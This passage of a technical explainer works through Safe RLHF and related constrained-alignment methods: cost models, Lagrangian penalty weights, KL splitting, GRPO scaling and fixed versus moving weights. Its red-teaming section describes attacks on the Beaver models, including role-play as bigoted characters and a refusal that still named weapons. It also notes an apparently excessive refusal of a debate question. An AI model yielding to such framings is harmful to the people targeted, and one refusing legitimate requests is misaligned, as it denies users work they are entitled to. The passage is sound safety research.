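
A developer who wants a dependable boundary could drop the rankings and train a classifier on the labels. Dai and colleagues tested this by training a safety classifier and using its raw output as the cost. GPT-4 then judged whether the resulting policy's answers were more harmless than those of the original Alpaca-7B. The policy improved, but by much less than the one trained with the full cost model.

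A likely explanation is that a classifier's raw output measures confidence more directly than severity. All harmful answers get the same label, so the network isn't trained to score detailed poison instructions above a mild insult. If the insult is easier to recognize, it may score higher. Rankings add information about severity, at least among answers to the same prompt. They matter most when every answer the policy writes is harmful, because training must then favor the less harmful ones.

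The experiment is fairly weak evidence for that explanation because it involved one small model from 2023, and Dai and colleagues give the result only as a point on a plot. They also write that when the safety labels are missing and the penalty weight stays fixed, the method turns into the older one of subtracting the cost at a weight chosen in advance. This follows from the algebra of offsets. An algorithm can adjust the penalty sensibly only if it can detect whether the policy has met the limit.

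Pandit and colleagues nevertheless chose a classifier. They started from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, Meta's language model tuned for conversation, added a classification layer, and trained it together with the network's last six layers. Their 2,500 examples included harmless answers, harmful answers to deceptive prompts, and safe answers that contain alarming words, such as an educational explanation of ethical hacking. They labeled an answer unsafe if it contained anything that could assist misuse, whatever the user's stated purpose.

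Their cost is the classifier's output after the logistic function, so it lies between 0 and 1, with the boundary at 0.5. Averages on this scale are easier to interpret than averages of unbounded scores. If the probabilities are accurate, an average cost of 0.05 means about 5 percent of the policy's answers are harmful. One extremely low score cannot offset several harmful answers, because no score falls below zero.

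The scale also has a disadvantage, because the logistic function is nearly flat at its ends. An answer with a raw output of 6 gets a cost of 0.998, and one with a raw output of 3 gets 0.953. A policy that moved from the first answer to the second would reduce its cost by less than 0.05, even if the second was considerably less harmful. Pandit and colleagues list their yes-or-no treatment of safety as a limitation and suggest severity scales as an extension.

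Their fine-tuned policy beat Safe RLHF in about 59 percent of human comparisons on harmlessness, counting ties as half. This seems to contradict the earlier classifier result, but they had also replaced the training data and swapped the adjustable penalty for a fixed one that applies only above the limit. They leave the separate effects of the cost model and the penalty to future work, so the comparison does not show whether rankings help.

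### Whether ranking can make a safe answer look harmful

Pandit and colleagues also give a theoretical argument against the combined loss. When two answers are both safe, the ranking term still raises the score of the slightly worse one. K answers have K labels but form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so comparisons grow faster than labels. They argue that with enough answers, the ranking term outweighs the label term and pushes a safe answer's score above zero.

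Their example has five answers and therefore ten comparisons. A very safe answer has a cost fixed at −0.9. Another answer is also safe, but raters consistently rank it as more harmful than the first. Its cost, C, feels an upward push from ten ranking terms and a downward push from five safety terms. The two balance when

5σ(C) = 10[1 − σ(C + 0.9)]

which gives a cost of about 0.1. The answer has a safe label and an unsafe score.

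The arithmetic is right for that loss, but it is a different loss from the one that Dai and colleagues print. In theirs, the average runs over pairs, and every pair includes a safety term for each of its two answers. An answer that appears in ten pairs contributes ten safety terms, so the labels gain weight at the same rate as the comparisons. The calculation below, which comes from neither paper, repeats the example with that count. The ten on each side cancels:

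σ(C) = 1 − σ(C + 0.9)

Since 1 − σ(z) equals σ(−z), the solution is C = −(C + 0.9), or C = −0.45. The disputed answer lies halfway between the safer answer and zero, and it stays there however many comparisons the dataset contains. For three to six answers per prompt, the range in the Safe RLHF data, the two ways of counting give these results:

| Answers per prompt | Comparisons | Disputed answer's cost, counting each label once per answer | Disputed answer's cost, counting labels once per pair |
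|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 6 | −0.12 | −0.45 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.12 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.31 | −0.45 |

The example also depends on holding the safer answer's score at −0.9. Even if each label counts only once per answer, the disputed answer's score in the five-answer case falls below zero once the safer answer's score drops below about −1.10. With the safer answer at −2, the disputed one settles at −0.52. During training, the labels and rankings both push the safer answer's score down, so it has no particular reason to stop at −0.9.

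A more general argument shows that no safe answer scores above zero at the minimum of the printed loss, however many answers there are. Suppose one did, and take the highest-scoring safe answer to that prompt. In each of its pairs, the safety term pushes its score C down with a slope of σ(C), which is more than one half because C is positive. The ranking term pushes the score up only if the other answer is ranked less harmful. Under the labeling rules, that other answer must also be safe, so its score is no higher and the upward slope is at most one half. The downward push is larger in every pair, so lowering C would reduce the loss, and the loss was not at its minimum.

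This argument assumes that the network can set each score independently and that raters follow the rule of ranking every safe answer above every unsafe one. Neither assumption holds perfectly in practice. The argument also depends on the published formula, so the objection would apply again if the training code counted each label once per answer.

The objection is partly valid. The ranking term keeps the score of the worse of two safe answers closer to zero than its label alone would, and a score near zero is more likely to cross it when the network processes unfamiliar text. Pandit and colleagues show safe answers to which the Safe RLHF cost model gives positive scores, but the balance of terms in the loss does not explain these errors.

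A second example in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* puts two answers in the wrong order. The safe answer has a cost of −0.92 and the harmful one has a cost of 2.61. The paper reports a Safe RLHF loss of about 12 for this correctly scored pair. Its calculation treats the safe answer as the "winning" one, but in the harm data of Dai and colleagues, the "winning" answer is the more harmful one. With the answers in the right order, the loss is about 0.44.

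### How far above zero a harmful answer should score

A cost model can rank every answer correctly and put each one on the right side of zero, yet still give the wrong average cost. Suppose a policy writes ten answers, nine with a true cost of −1 and one with a true cost of 20. The average is 1.1, which violates a limit of zero. If the cost model scores the harmful answer at 3 and the others at −1, the ranking and signs are still correct, but the average falls to −0.6, which is within the limit.

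Li and colleagues argue that this kind of error is common when a system learns its safety limits from comparisons. They study a robot or vehicle that takes many steps, where one accident, such as hitting an obstacle, tends to lead to others. Total costs are therefore heavy-tailed, meaning a few runs have far higher costs than the rest. They contend that Bradley-Terry models tend to produce more symmetric distributions, which miss the extreme cases and so underestimate the average cost.

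Their starting point is nearly the same as the loss of Dai and colleagues. Raters compare two runs and also label each one safe or unsafe. In place of a borderline answer, Li and colleagues imagine a run whose true cost exactly equals the unknown limit, and they give it a learned cost of zero. They then change the safety term for unsafe runs from −log σ(C) to

−log σ(C − δ)

where δ is a positive number that sets the width of what they call a dead zone. A score just above zero no longer satisfies the loss, because an unsafe run now has to exceed δ. At a cost of 1.5, an unsafe run adds 0.20 to the original loss. With δ set to 2, it adds 0.97, and the upward push on the score is more than three times as strong.

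Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point and with the same learning rate, training with the dead zone gives every unsafe run a higher cost at each later step than training without it. They conclude that the learned distribution has a heavier right tail, meaning that high costs become more probable. This is a weaker result than recovering the true distribution, because adding the same amount to every unsafe run's cost would also make high costs more probable, without separating a disaster from a minor violation. In the example of ten answers, raising the harmful one from 3 to 8 would bring the average only to −0.1, still under the limit. A larger margin would correct the error, but too large a margin would make the policy needlessly cautious, and neither the rankings nor the yes-or-no labels determine the right size.

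Their loss also includes a term that favors widely spread cost scores. It subtracts a multiple of the variance of the scores in each batch, divided by a measure of how uncertain the preference labels are. Spread matters because a cost model that gives nearly the same score to everything gives the policy little indication of which behavior to change. The penalty on squared scores in Safe RLHF has the opposite effect, pulling scores together around zero.

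The complete method, preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL), trains the cost model on existing comparisons, then adjusts it with new labels while the policy learns. Li and colleagues report that it matched the true safety requirements better than earlier methods on standard safe reinforcement learning benchmarks. Researchers can check the learned cost on these benchmarks because the true cost is known, but human judgements of text don't provide a known true cost.

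The argument about accidents that lead to further accidents does not directly apply to a model that writes one answer to one prompt. Differences in severity could still produce the same heavy tail, because a policy may write many harmless answers and, rarely, one that could kill people. Yes-or-no labels do not record these differences, and rankings within a prompt never compare a mildly harmful answer to one question with a lethal answer to another. One way to choose the margin δ is to use severity levels like those in PKU-SafeRLHF and make δ larger for answers that could cause more damage.

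## How the cost score becomes a penalty during training

After training the reward and cost models, Dai and colleagues hold both fixed and use their scores to fine-tune the policy. The algorithm subtracts a weighted cost from the reward as a penalty. The weight rises when the policy's average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

### From a rule for every answer to a limit on the average

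Ideally, a policy would never write a harmful answer. Dai and colleagues express this as

maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y

where E is the average over prompts and the policy's answers. A language model gives almost every possible string of words some probability, however small, so it can't strictly satisfy this rule. Training also covers only a sample of answers, which can't show that all the others are safe. The researchers therefore maximize the average reward J_R(π) and require only that the average cost J_C(π) stay at or below τ, as Ray and colleagues did for simulated robots. An algorithm can estimate the average cost from a batch of answers and lower it in small steps, just as it raises the average reward. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the same problem with the KL penalty written into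 the quantity to be maximized.

A limit on the average cost still permits some harmful answers. Suppose every harmless answer has a cost score of −4 and every harmful one has a score of 2. A limit of 0 then allows up to two thirds of the answers to be harmful, while a limit of −3 allows up to one sixth. This is a reason to set the limit below zero, which Dai and colleagues describe in their conference slides as a way "to overshoot the constraint". Developers have to find a suitable value by experiment. Some later methods use stricter limits than one on the average.

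The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty:

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0 of −J_R(π) + λ(J_C(π) − τ)

Training looks for a policy that minimizes a total equal to the penalty weight λ times the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit, minus the average reward. It also adjusts λ in the direction that increases this total. Suppose policy A earns an average reward of 5 and exceeds the limit by 1, while policy B earns 3 and stays 0.5 below the limit. At λ = 1, A has the lower total (−4 versus −3.5), but at λ = 2, B does (−4 versus −3). Because λ can keep rising while a policy breaks the limit, no amount of reward can make up for a lasting violation. If the policy stays below the limit, the total is largest at λ = 0, so the penalty disappears.

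This works only if some policy can meet the limit with room to spare, a requirement called Slater's condition. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under this condition, the constrained problem is equivalent to training a policy against the worst penalty weights in a wide enough bounded range. If no policy can meet the limit, for example because an offset in the cost scores puts even refusals above the limit, λ cannot settle at any value.

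### One training step

At each training step, the policy generates two answers to every prompt in a batch, and the reward and cost models score each complete answer.

A score for a whole answer doesn't show which words raised or lowered it. PPO therefore uses another network, called a critic, to predict the final score from the text so far. Safe RLHF needs two critics, one for reward and one for cost. A token's advantage is how much it changes a critic's prediction. For example, if the predicted cost drops from 1 to −2 when an answer to a dangerous question opens with "I can't", those words have a cost advantage of about −3. To reduce noise, Dai and colleagues use generalized advantage estimation, a standard method that combines predictions from several tokens.

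The algorithm then combines the reward advantage A_R and the cost advantage A_C:

A = (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the two weights add up to 1, so a large λ changes the balance between reward and cost without making the updates much larger. The table shows the result for a token that might be part of a workable crime plan, with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3.

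| λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −2.00 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −2.50 |

PPO makes tokens with a positive combined advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. To keep each update small, it removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has changed by more than 10 percent from its value when the policy generated the answer.

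Developers need to combine the reward and cost advantages before applying PPO's clipping. The published formula clips the two separately and then subtracts the cost term, which reverses the effect of clipping on cost. As written, the formula does not push down the probability of a costly token that has already become more than 10 percent likelier, but it keeps pushing down one that has already become much rarer.

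Each update also trains the policy to imitate example answers from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers, to help it keep its ordinary abilities. Dai and colleagues used Alpaca because they had no access to LLaMA's pretraining text. Finally, the algorithm adjusts λ using a moving average of recent cost scores, and the next batch starts with the updated policy and λ.

### Why the KL penalty appears in both scores

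Safe RLHF splits the KL penalty between the reward and the cost. Let k stand for the logarithm in that penalty, log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). The algorithm subtracts (β/2)k from the reward and adds (β/2)k to the cost. The combined signal is then

[R − (β/2)k − λ(C + (β/2)k)] / (1 + λ) = (R − λC) / (1 + λ) − (β/2)k

The factor 1 + λ cancels in the last term, so the KL penalty has a weight of β/2 whatever λ is. If the whole KL penalty were in the reward, its weight would be β/(1 + λ). Dai and colleagues set β to 0.1, so splitting the KL penalty between the reward and the cost gives it a constant weight of 0.05. Without the split, the weight would still be 0.05 at λ = 1 but only 0.01 at λ = 9, so the limit on the policy's drift would be weakest when the cost penalty was strongest. Pandit and colleagues use a fixed penalty on the cost instead of a changing λ, and they keep the whole KL penalty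 in the reward.

The split also makes the KL penalty grow with λ relative to the reward. Multiplying the signal by 1 + λ shows this, since it gives R − λC − (1 + λ)(β/2)k. In the formula for the best policy at a given λ, (1 + λ)β/2 therefore replaces β. As λ rises, the policy avoids cost more strongly and responds less to differences in helpfulness. At very high λ, the reward has almost no influence, and training mainly balances cost against drift from the reference model.

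The KL penalty in the cost doesn't count towards the limit, because the moving average that controls λ includes only the cost model's scores.

### How the penalty weight moves

Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of λ:

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ(J_C − τ)

Here J_C is the moving average of cost and α is a learning rate. Using the logarithm keeps λ positive.

Suppose α = 0.04, λ = 1 and the limit τ = −3. If the average cost is 2, it is 5 above the limit, so ln λ rises by 0.04 × 1 × 5 = 0.2 and λ becomes about 1.22. If the next average is −4, it is 1 below the limit, so ln λ falls by 0.04 × 1.22 × 1, or about 0.05, and λ drops to about 1.16. A real moving average would change more gradually.

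A simpler rule adds α(J_C − τ) to λ directly and replaces any negative result with zero. In this example it gives almost the same values, 1.20 and 1.16. The two rules' values move further apart if the policy stays over the limit, because the logarithmic rule multiplies each change by the current λ. The next table shows what happens if the average cost remains at 2.

| Updates | λ under the logarithmic rule | λ under the simpler rule |
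|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 3.26 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 6.26 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 21.91 | 2.20 |

After six updates, the reward's weight in the combined advantage is 4 percent under the logarithmic rule and 31 percent under the simpler one. The logarithmic rule also raises λ slowly when λ is very small. Starting from 0.01, with the average cost still 5 above the limit, λ would take about 500 updates to return to 1. In practice the average cost should fall as the penalty grows, so training may not follow either path, but the calculation shows why the learning rate and the starting value of λ matter.

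### The Beaver experiment

In 2023, Dai and colleagues tested the method in three rounds of training that turned Alpaca-7B into Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Each round started from the previous round's policy, which also became the new reference model. The KL penalty therefore restarted from zero each round, so the final model could drift further from Alpaca than in a single round.

| Setting | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
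|---|---|---|---|
| Cost threshold τ | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate α for λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on imitating the Alpaca dataset | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Human raters judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of Beaver-v3's. Human raters and GPT-4 also compared answers from pairs of models, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. The table gives Beaver-v3's gains over Alpaca-7B and the win rate each gain implies on the usual Elo scale.

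| Judge | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 364 points (89 percent) | 238 points (80 percent) |
| GPT-4 | 245 points (80 percent) | 268 points (82 percent) |

The differences between rounds were also what one would expect under a limit on cost. The researchers plotted the reward and cost of each model's answers, using scorers trained on data from all three rounds. The first round lowered costs overall, and the second reduced the number of answers with costs above zero. The third mainly raised the reward while keeping most costs below zero. However, the scorers were trained on the same labels that guided the models' training, so the plots are weaker evidence than the human judgements.

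Before the second and third rounds, the research team attacked the latest model and added successful prompts to the training set, a practice called red-teaming. In some failures, the model refused but gave the harmful information anyway. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined to answer and then discussed the merits of a small concealed knife and a semiautomatic gun. Other attacks asked the model to play a bigoted character, explain the advantages of something harmful, or write a discriminatory rule into a Python program. Beaver-v3 refused the published examples.

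One of those refusals may have been excessive. When asked for the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 gave arguments about academic standards and overcrowding. The researchers counted this as a successful attack, and Beaver-v3 refused to answer. A student preparing for a debate could reasonably want Beaver-v2's answer.

The fall in harmful answers is too large to be explained by rater disagreement, but the test was narrow. It covered one small model and single questions rather than conversations. The researchers built the evaluation set from prompts for their 14 harm categories, public datasets kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. The model had therefore trained on attacks by the same people who wrote some of the test questions. The researchers also changed the prompts, labels, scoring models and thresholds between rounds, so the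 experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the moving penalty. A separate comparison with fixed weights addresses that question more directly.

### Delay, oscillation and memory

The penalty weight λ tends to adjust late. Averaging recent costs reduces noise, but it also makes λ partly reflect an older policy. The policy then needs many updates to respond to a new λ.

The update rule also leads to overshooting. λ keeps rising as long as the average cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the policy first complies. The penalty may by then be stronger than necessary. If so, cost keeps falling, and the policy becomes less helpful while reducing cost further than the limit requires. λ then declines until the cost rises past the limit again, and the cycle can repeat. Lowering α makes λ change more slowly but can leave the policy over the limit for longer.

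This cycling makes it hard to prove that training will reach a good policy. Some guarantees cover only the average of the policies produced during training, but a developer usually wants to release the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) aims for a guarantee about the last policy. It treats Safe RLHF as one case of a general loop that alternates between updating the policy and updating λ.

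Liu and colleagues instead take several steps on the penalty weights for each step on the policy. They prove that a version of this procedure approaches a point where small changes to the policy no longer help. For the proof, they assume that the objective is strongly concave in the penalty weights, meaning that it curves downward by at least a fixed amount. The ordinary penalty term λ(J_C − τ) is linear in λ, so the standard Safe RLHF objective doesn't meet this assumption unless it is modified.

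Safe RLHF needs more memory than ordinary PPO training, which uses a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a critic. Safe RLHF adds a cost model and a second critic. If all six networks have seven billion parameters and each parameter takes two bytes, they occupy 84 gigabytes, and training the policy and both critics takes additional memory. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) cites Safe RLHF's high memory and computing requirements as a drawback and proposes a method that avoids some of them.

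### Capping the penalty for models that read images

In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji and colleagues applied the same objective to models that answer questions about pictures. Training was unstable, and they found that ordinary updates to λ could cause the model to collapse. They therefore added an upper limit, which they call a budget bound:

λ_new = the value in [0, ν_max] closest to λ − α(b − J_C)

Here b is the cost budget, which plays the role of τ, and ν_max is the maximum penalty weight. If the average cost exceeds b, λ rises until it reaches ν_max. An appendix to the paper also includes the older logarithmic rule without the cap, so it is not entirely clear how the researchers combined the two.

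In the training curves, the model exceeded the safety threshold at first, and λ quickly rose to its upper bound and stayed there while harmful answers became less likely. λ then oscillated along with the reward and cost, and the average cost stayed near the threshold. Towards the end, the reward and cost settled and λ fell to zero.

The final drop in λ to zero suggests that the policy could keep improving its reward without becoming more harmful. If higher reward still required more harm, λ would normally have to stay above zero to hold the cost at the limit. Perhaps the policy had almost stopped producing harmful answers, so training had few examples in which a more harmful answer earned more reward.

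The cap also means that a policy can remain over the limit if the extra reward exceeds ν_max times the excess cost. Without the cap, λ can grow until even a large reward can't outweigh the penalty for a violation. The cap makes training more stable, but it is another number developers have to choose in advance, and too low a value turns the method into training with a fixed penalty weight.

Ji and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2-VL, three image-text models with about seven billion parameters each. GPT-4o compared each fine-tuned model with its original version on five benchmarks, so a 50 percent win rate means no change. The fine-tuned models won between 53 and 85 percent of comparisons on safety and between 58 and 87 percent on helpfulness. For Qwen2-VL, both win rates stayed near 70 percent across different starting values of λ.

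Training for safety alone could produce a much safer model than Safe RLHF-V does. On the researchers' own benchmark, PPO training on only the safety preferences gave LLaVA-1.5 a safety win rate of 96 percent, compared with 58 percent under Safe RLHF-V. A method that stops penalizing cost below a threshold will likely give up some safety for helpfulness. Whether 58 percent is enough depends on how often the remaining answers are harmful, which a win rate doesn't measure.

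### Training without critics

Newer methods save memory by replacing the critics with comparisons among several answers to the same prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average score of the other answers from each answer's score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation.

With RLOO, it makes no difference whether developers combine reward and cost before or after subtracting the averages. The result is the same, and λ keeps its original meaning. With GRPO the order matters because of the division. Developers can calculate R − λC for each answer and standardize the result, or they can standardize reward and cost separately and then combine them:

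(R − mean R)/σ_R − λ(C − mean C)/σ_C

Here σ_R and σ_C are the standard deviations of reward and cost within the group. Multiplying the expression by σ_R shows that the cost has a weight of λσ_R/σ_C on the original scales. If the standard deviation is 2 for rewards and 0.5 for costs, a λ of 1 acts like a λ of 4. If the two values are swapped, it acts like a λ of 0.25.

The ratio changes from prompt to prompt. If it were constant, it would do little harm, because the algorithm could settle on a different λ. When four refusals have costs of −4.1, −4.0, −4.0 and −3.9, standardizing turns the first and last costs into −1.4 and 1.4. When another prompt has two refusals with costs of −4 and two harmful answers with costs of 2, those costs become −1 and 1. The trivial difference between refusals then affects training more than the difference between refusing and complying. Separate scaling can thus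 bring back the pressure for ever safer refusals that the limit on cost was supposed to remove.

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) recommend scaling rewards and costs separately before combining them, so that a given penalty weight λ has the same influence whatever units the scores use. If the raw scores are combined first and costs vary much more than rewards, the cost term can dominate even when λ is small. They also object that combining first makes the number used to scale the combined scores depend on λ, so changing one penalty weight affects the size of every term in the update. This shared divisor changes the size of the update and how much each prompt contributes to training, but not the ratio between the terms within a single group.

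The researchers also acknowledge that separate scaling doesn't exactly preserve the original constrained objective. They justify it mainly by how training behaves. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, an agent had to reach a goal while limiting how often it stepped on lava or let its battery run low. With combined scores, violations fell almost to zero early in training, even though the learned penalty weights were small. With separate scaling, violation rates moved towards the permitted 1 percent, and results varied less between runs.

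They then trained a three-billion-parameter model to plan driving routes, with a target of 99 percent compliance in avoiding collisions, staying on drivable ground and driving in the right direction. The table gives an overall driving score from 0 to 1 for real scenes and for synthetic scenes that test recovery from errors.

| Method | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, scores combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
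| GRPO, scores scaled separately | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with critics and a moving penalty | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Separate scaling did better than combined scores in both settings, but PPO slightly outperformed it on the synthetic scenes. The separately scaled version improved compliance but missed the target, staying on drivable ground in only 93 percent of real scenes.

The third test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The reward favored short answers, while the constraints covered correctness and format. For a seven-billion-parameter model, separate scaling raised accuracy from 73 percent to 89 percent, which is about the same accuracy as PPO with critics.

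These results support separate scaling for binary costs like the one Girgis and colleagues used, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If no answer in a group breaks the rule, the costs are all equal, so scaling has no difference to magnify. If one answer in eight breaks it, standardizing raises that answer's cost to about 2.6, whereas if half the group breaks it, each violation gets a cost of 1. The method therefore penalizes a violation more when it is rare within its group, which may be desirable for safety.

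None of the three tests used a learned cost model, which gives continuous scores and so nearly always produces small differences between safe answers. A possible compromise is to divide reward and cost by spreads measured across many prompts. This would put them on similar scales and keep the ratio between them nearly constant, so λ could adjust to it. With any scaling, developers should compare the cost model's original scores with τ when updating λ, because standardized costs average zero in every group and can't show whether the policy has met the limit.

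## Fixed weights, moving penalties and training without reinforcement learning

A moving penalty weight can lag and oscillate, and it gives developers more settings to choose. Fixed weighting is simpler because developers pick λ in advance and train the policy on R − λC throughout. In theory, the right fixed weight produces the same policy as a limit on average cost, so the limit only adds a way to find that weight. The formula behind this result also led to several methods that need no reinforcement learning.

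### Why the right fixed weight gives the same policy

For a given λ, the best policy is, as before,

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp[(R(x, y) − λC(x, y)) / β] / Z_λ(x)

To see why no other policy does better, solve the formula for R − λC, which equals β log(π_λ / π_ref) + β log Z_λ. Training maximizes the average of R − λC minus the KL penalty. With this substitution, that quantity becomes, for any policy π and any prompt,

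β log Z_λ(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second contains the KL divergence between π and π_λ, which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. So no other policy can do as well as π_λ.

Now add the limit. Let J(π) be the average reward minus the KL penalty, and suppose that π_λ has an average cost of exactly τ. Any other policy π that meets the limit satisfies

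J(π) ≤ J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − τ) ≤ J(π_λ) − λ(J_C(π_λ) − τ) = J(π_λ)

The first step holds because J_C(π) − τ is zero or negative, so subtracting a nonnegative multiple of it can't lower the total. The second holds because π_λ has the highest penalized reward at this λ. In the last step the penalty is zero because the cost of π_λ equals the limit. So no policy within the limit earns more reward than π_λ. If the policy trained on reward alone already meets the limit, the same argument works with λ = 0.

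Some finite λ brings the average cost down to τ if Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy has an average cost strictly below τ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* shows that average cost never rises as λ rises. It falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost among the policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. At very large λ, the policy gives almost all its probability to the least harmful answers available, so the average cost approaches its lowest achievable value, which is below τ under Slater's condition. If τ were exactly that lowest value, no finite λ would reach it.

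The argument also assumes that training can set the probability of every answer to every prompt independently. This isn't true of a real network, because changing its parameters to alter one answer's probability also alters others. A particular network may be unable to represent π_λ, and possibly no fixed weight will then lead to the best policy within the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* leaves this case to future work because the problem may no longer be convex. Large networks are flexible, so this may make little difference in practice.

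### One prompt with three possible answers

To see how λ and the limit correspond, suppose the reference model gives each of three answers to a prompt equally often and β is 1.

| Answer | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 3 | 4 |
| Safe help | 2 | −1 |
| Refusal | −1 | −3 |

The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(R − λC). At λ = 0, the three values are 20.1, 7.4 and 0.4, so the policy produces the harmful compliant answer 72 percent of the time.

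| λ | Harmful compliance | Safe help | Refusal | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 27% | 1% | 2.58 | 2.68 |
| 0.42 | 23% | 69% | 8% | 0 | 1.99 |
| 0.70 | 6% | 78% | 16% | −1 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 1% | 72% | 27% | −1.46 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 73% | −2.46 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −3 | −1 |

A limit of 0 leads to a λ of about 0.42, and fixing λ at 0.42 gives the same policy. That policy still gives the harmful answer 23 percent of the time, because the negative costs of the other two answers offset its cost in the average. A limit of −1 raises λ to about 0.70, which cuts harmful answers to 6 percent but doubles refusals to 16 percent. No other weight produces more safe help. At λ = 10 the policy refuses almost every time, even though a safe and useful answer is available.

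Fixing the limit is more robust than fixing the weight when the scoring models change. If a retrained reward model doubles every reward, keeping λ at 0.42 raises the rate of harmful compliance to 47 percent, while keeping the limit at 0 raises λ to about 0.67 and leaves the rate near 20 percent. The same applies to a new reference model, a different β or a different mix of prompts, because each changes the λ that a given limit requires.

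The match between λ and the limit depends on the KL penalty. Without it, the policy would always give whichever answer has the highest R − λC. That is harmful compliance for any λ below 0.2 and safe help for any λ between 0.2 and 1.5, so average cost would jump from 4 to −1 as λ passes 0.2. The best policy under a limit of 0 would mix 20 percent harmful compliance with 80 percent safe help. At λ = 0.2 every mixture of those two answers has the same score, so training at that weight would not favor the right one. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the assumption that fixing a weight always solves the constrained problem.

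### Seven fixed weights against a moving one

Dai and colleagues compared fixed weights with Safe RLHF's moving penalty. They trained policies with weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and GPT-4 judged each policy's answers against those of the original Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but made the other worse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the improvements were smaller than those from the moving penalty. The researchers concluded that an adjustable ratio handles the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better than a fixed one.

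The theory implies that some fixed weight should have done equally well. The researchers may have missed it because they tried too few weights. In the example with three answers, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.5 cuts harmful compliance from 71 to 16 percent, and the weight for a limit of zero lies between those two weights.

However, a finer set of weights probably wouldn't have matched the moving penalty. In theory, a higher λ never raises average cost, and it never raises reward net of the KL penalty. Any weight up to 2 should therefore be no safer than the run at 2, and any weight from 1 upwards should be no more helpful than the run at 1. Every weight falls into at least one of these ranges. So if the moving penalty beat both runs on both safety and helpfulness, as the paper's wording suggests, no fixed weight should match it on both.

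Training dynamics are a more likely explanation. The theory describes fully optimized policies, but a PPO run stops after a limited number of updates. With a moving penalty, the policy can learn to avoid harm while λ is high, then become more helpful after λ falls, whereas a fixed weight applies the same pressure throughout. Two runs that would eventually reach the same policy can therefore differ when training stops. Researchers could test this directly by training a second policy with the weight fixed from the start at the value where λ settles in a Safe RLHF run.

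Scaling could also matter. In Safe RLHF, the KL penalty has an effective strength of (1 + λ)β/2 relative to the reward. Dai and colleagues give the formula for fixed weighting as just R − νC, where ν is the weight. If the fixed-weight runs used an ordinary KL penalty of strength β, Safe RLHF would restrain drift 5.5 times as strongly at a weight of 10. This might help explain the poor results at high weights, but not the result at a weight of 1, where the two methods would restrain drift equally.

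GPT-4's judgements add further uncertainty because they are reported as win rates, while the theory concerns average scores from the reward and cost models. Wachi and colleagues point out that the Safe RLHF study judged helpfulness and safety on the same red-teaming prompts. In their own early experiments, doing this made safe models look more helpful than the researchers thought they were. It isn't clear that this would favor a moving penalty, since a high fixed weight also makes a policy safe, but it could hide losses in helpfulness on ordinary questions.

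The experiment therefore shows that the moving penalty found a good balance without a search over weights, but not that a well-chosen fixed weight would have failed.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* tested the choice of weight in 2026 without fine-tuning the policy against the scores. A frozen model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest R − λC, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. They calculated beforehand which λ should just meet their cost limit. Smaller weights exceeded the limit, and larger ones met it but gave up more helpfulness than necessary. The pattern appeared in Llama and Qwen models with three billion parameters and in a Llama model with eight billion. These results support the theory in a setting without the difficulties of PPO, so they don't show how training dynamics affect the outcome.

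### Training directly on preferences

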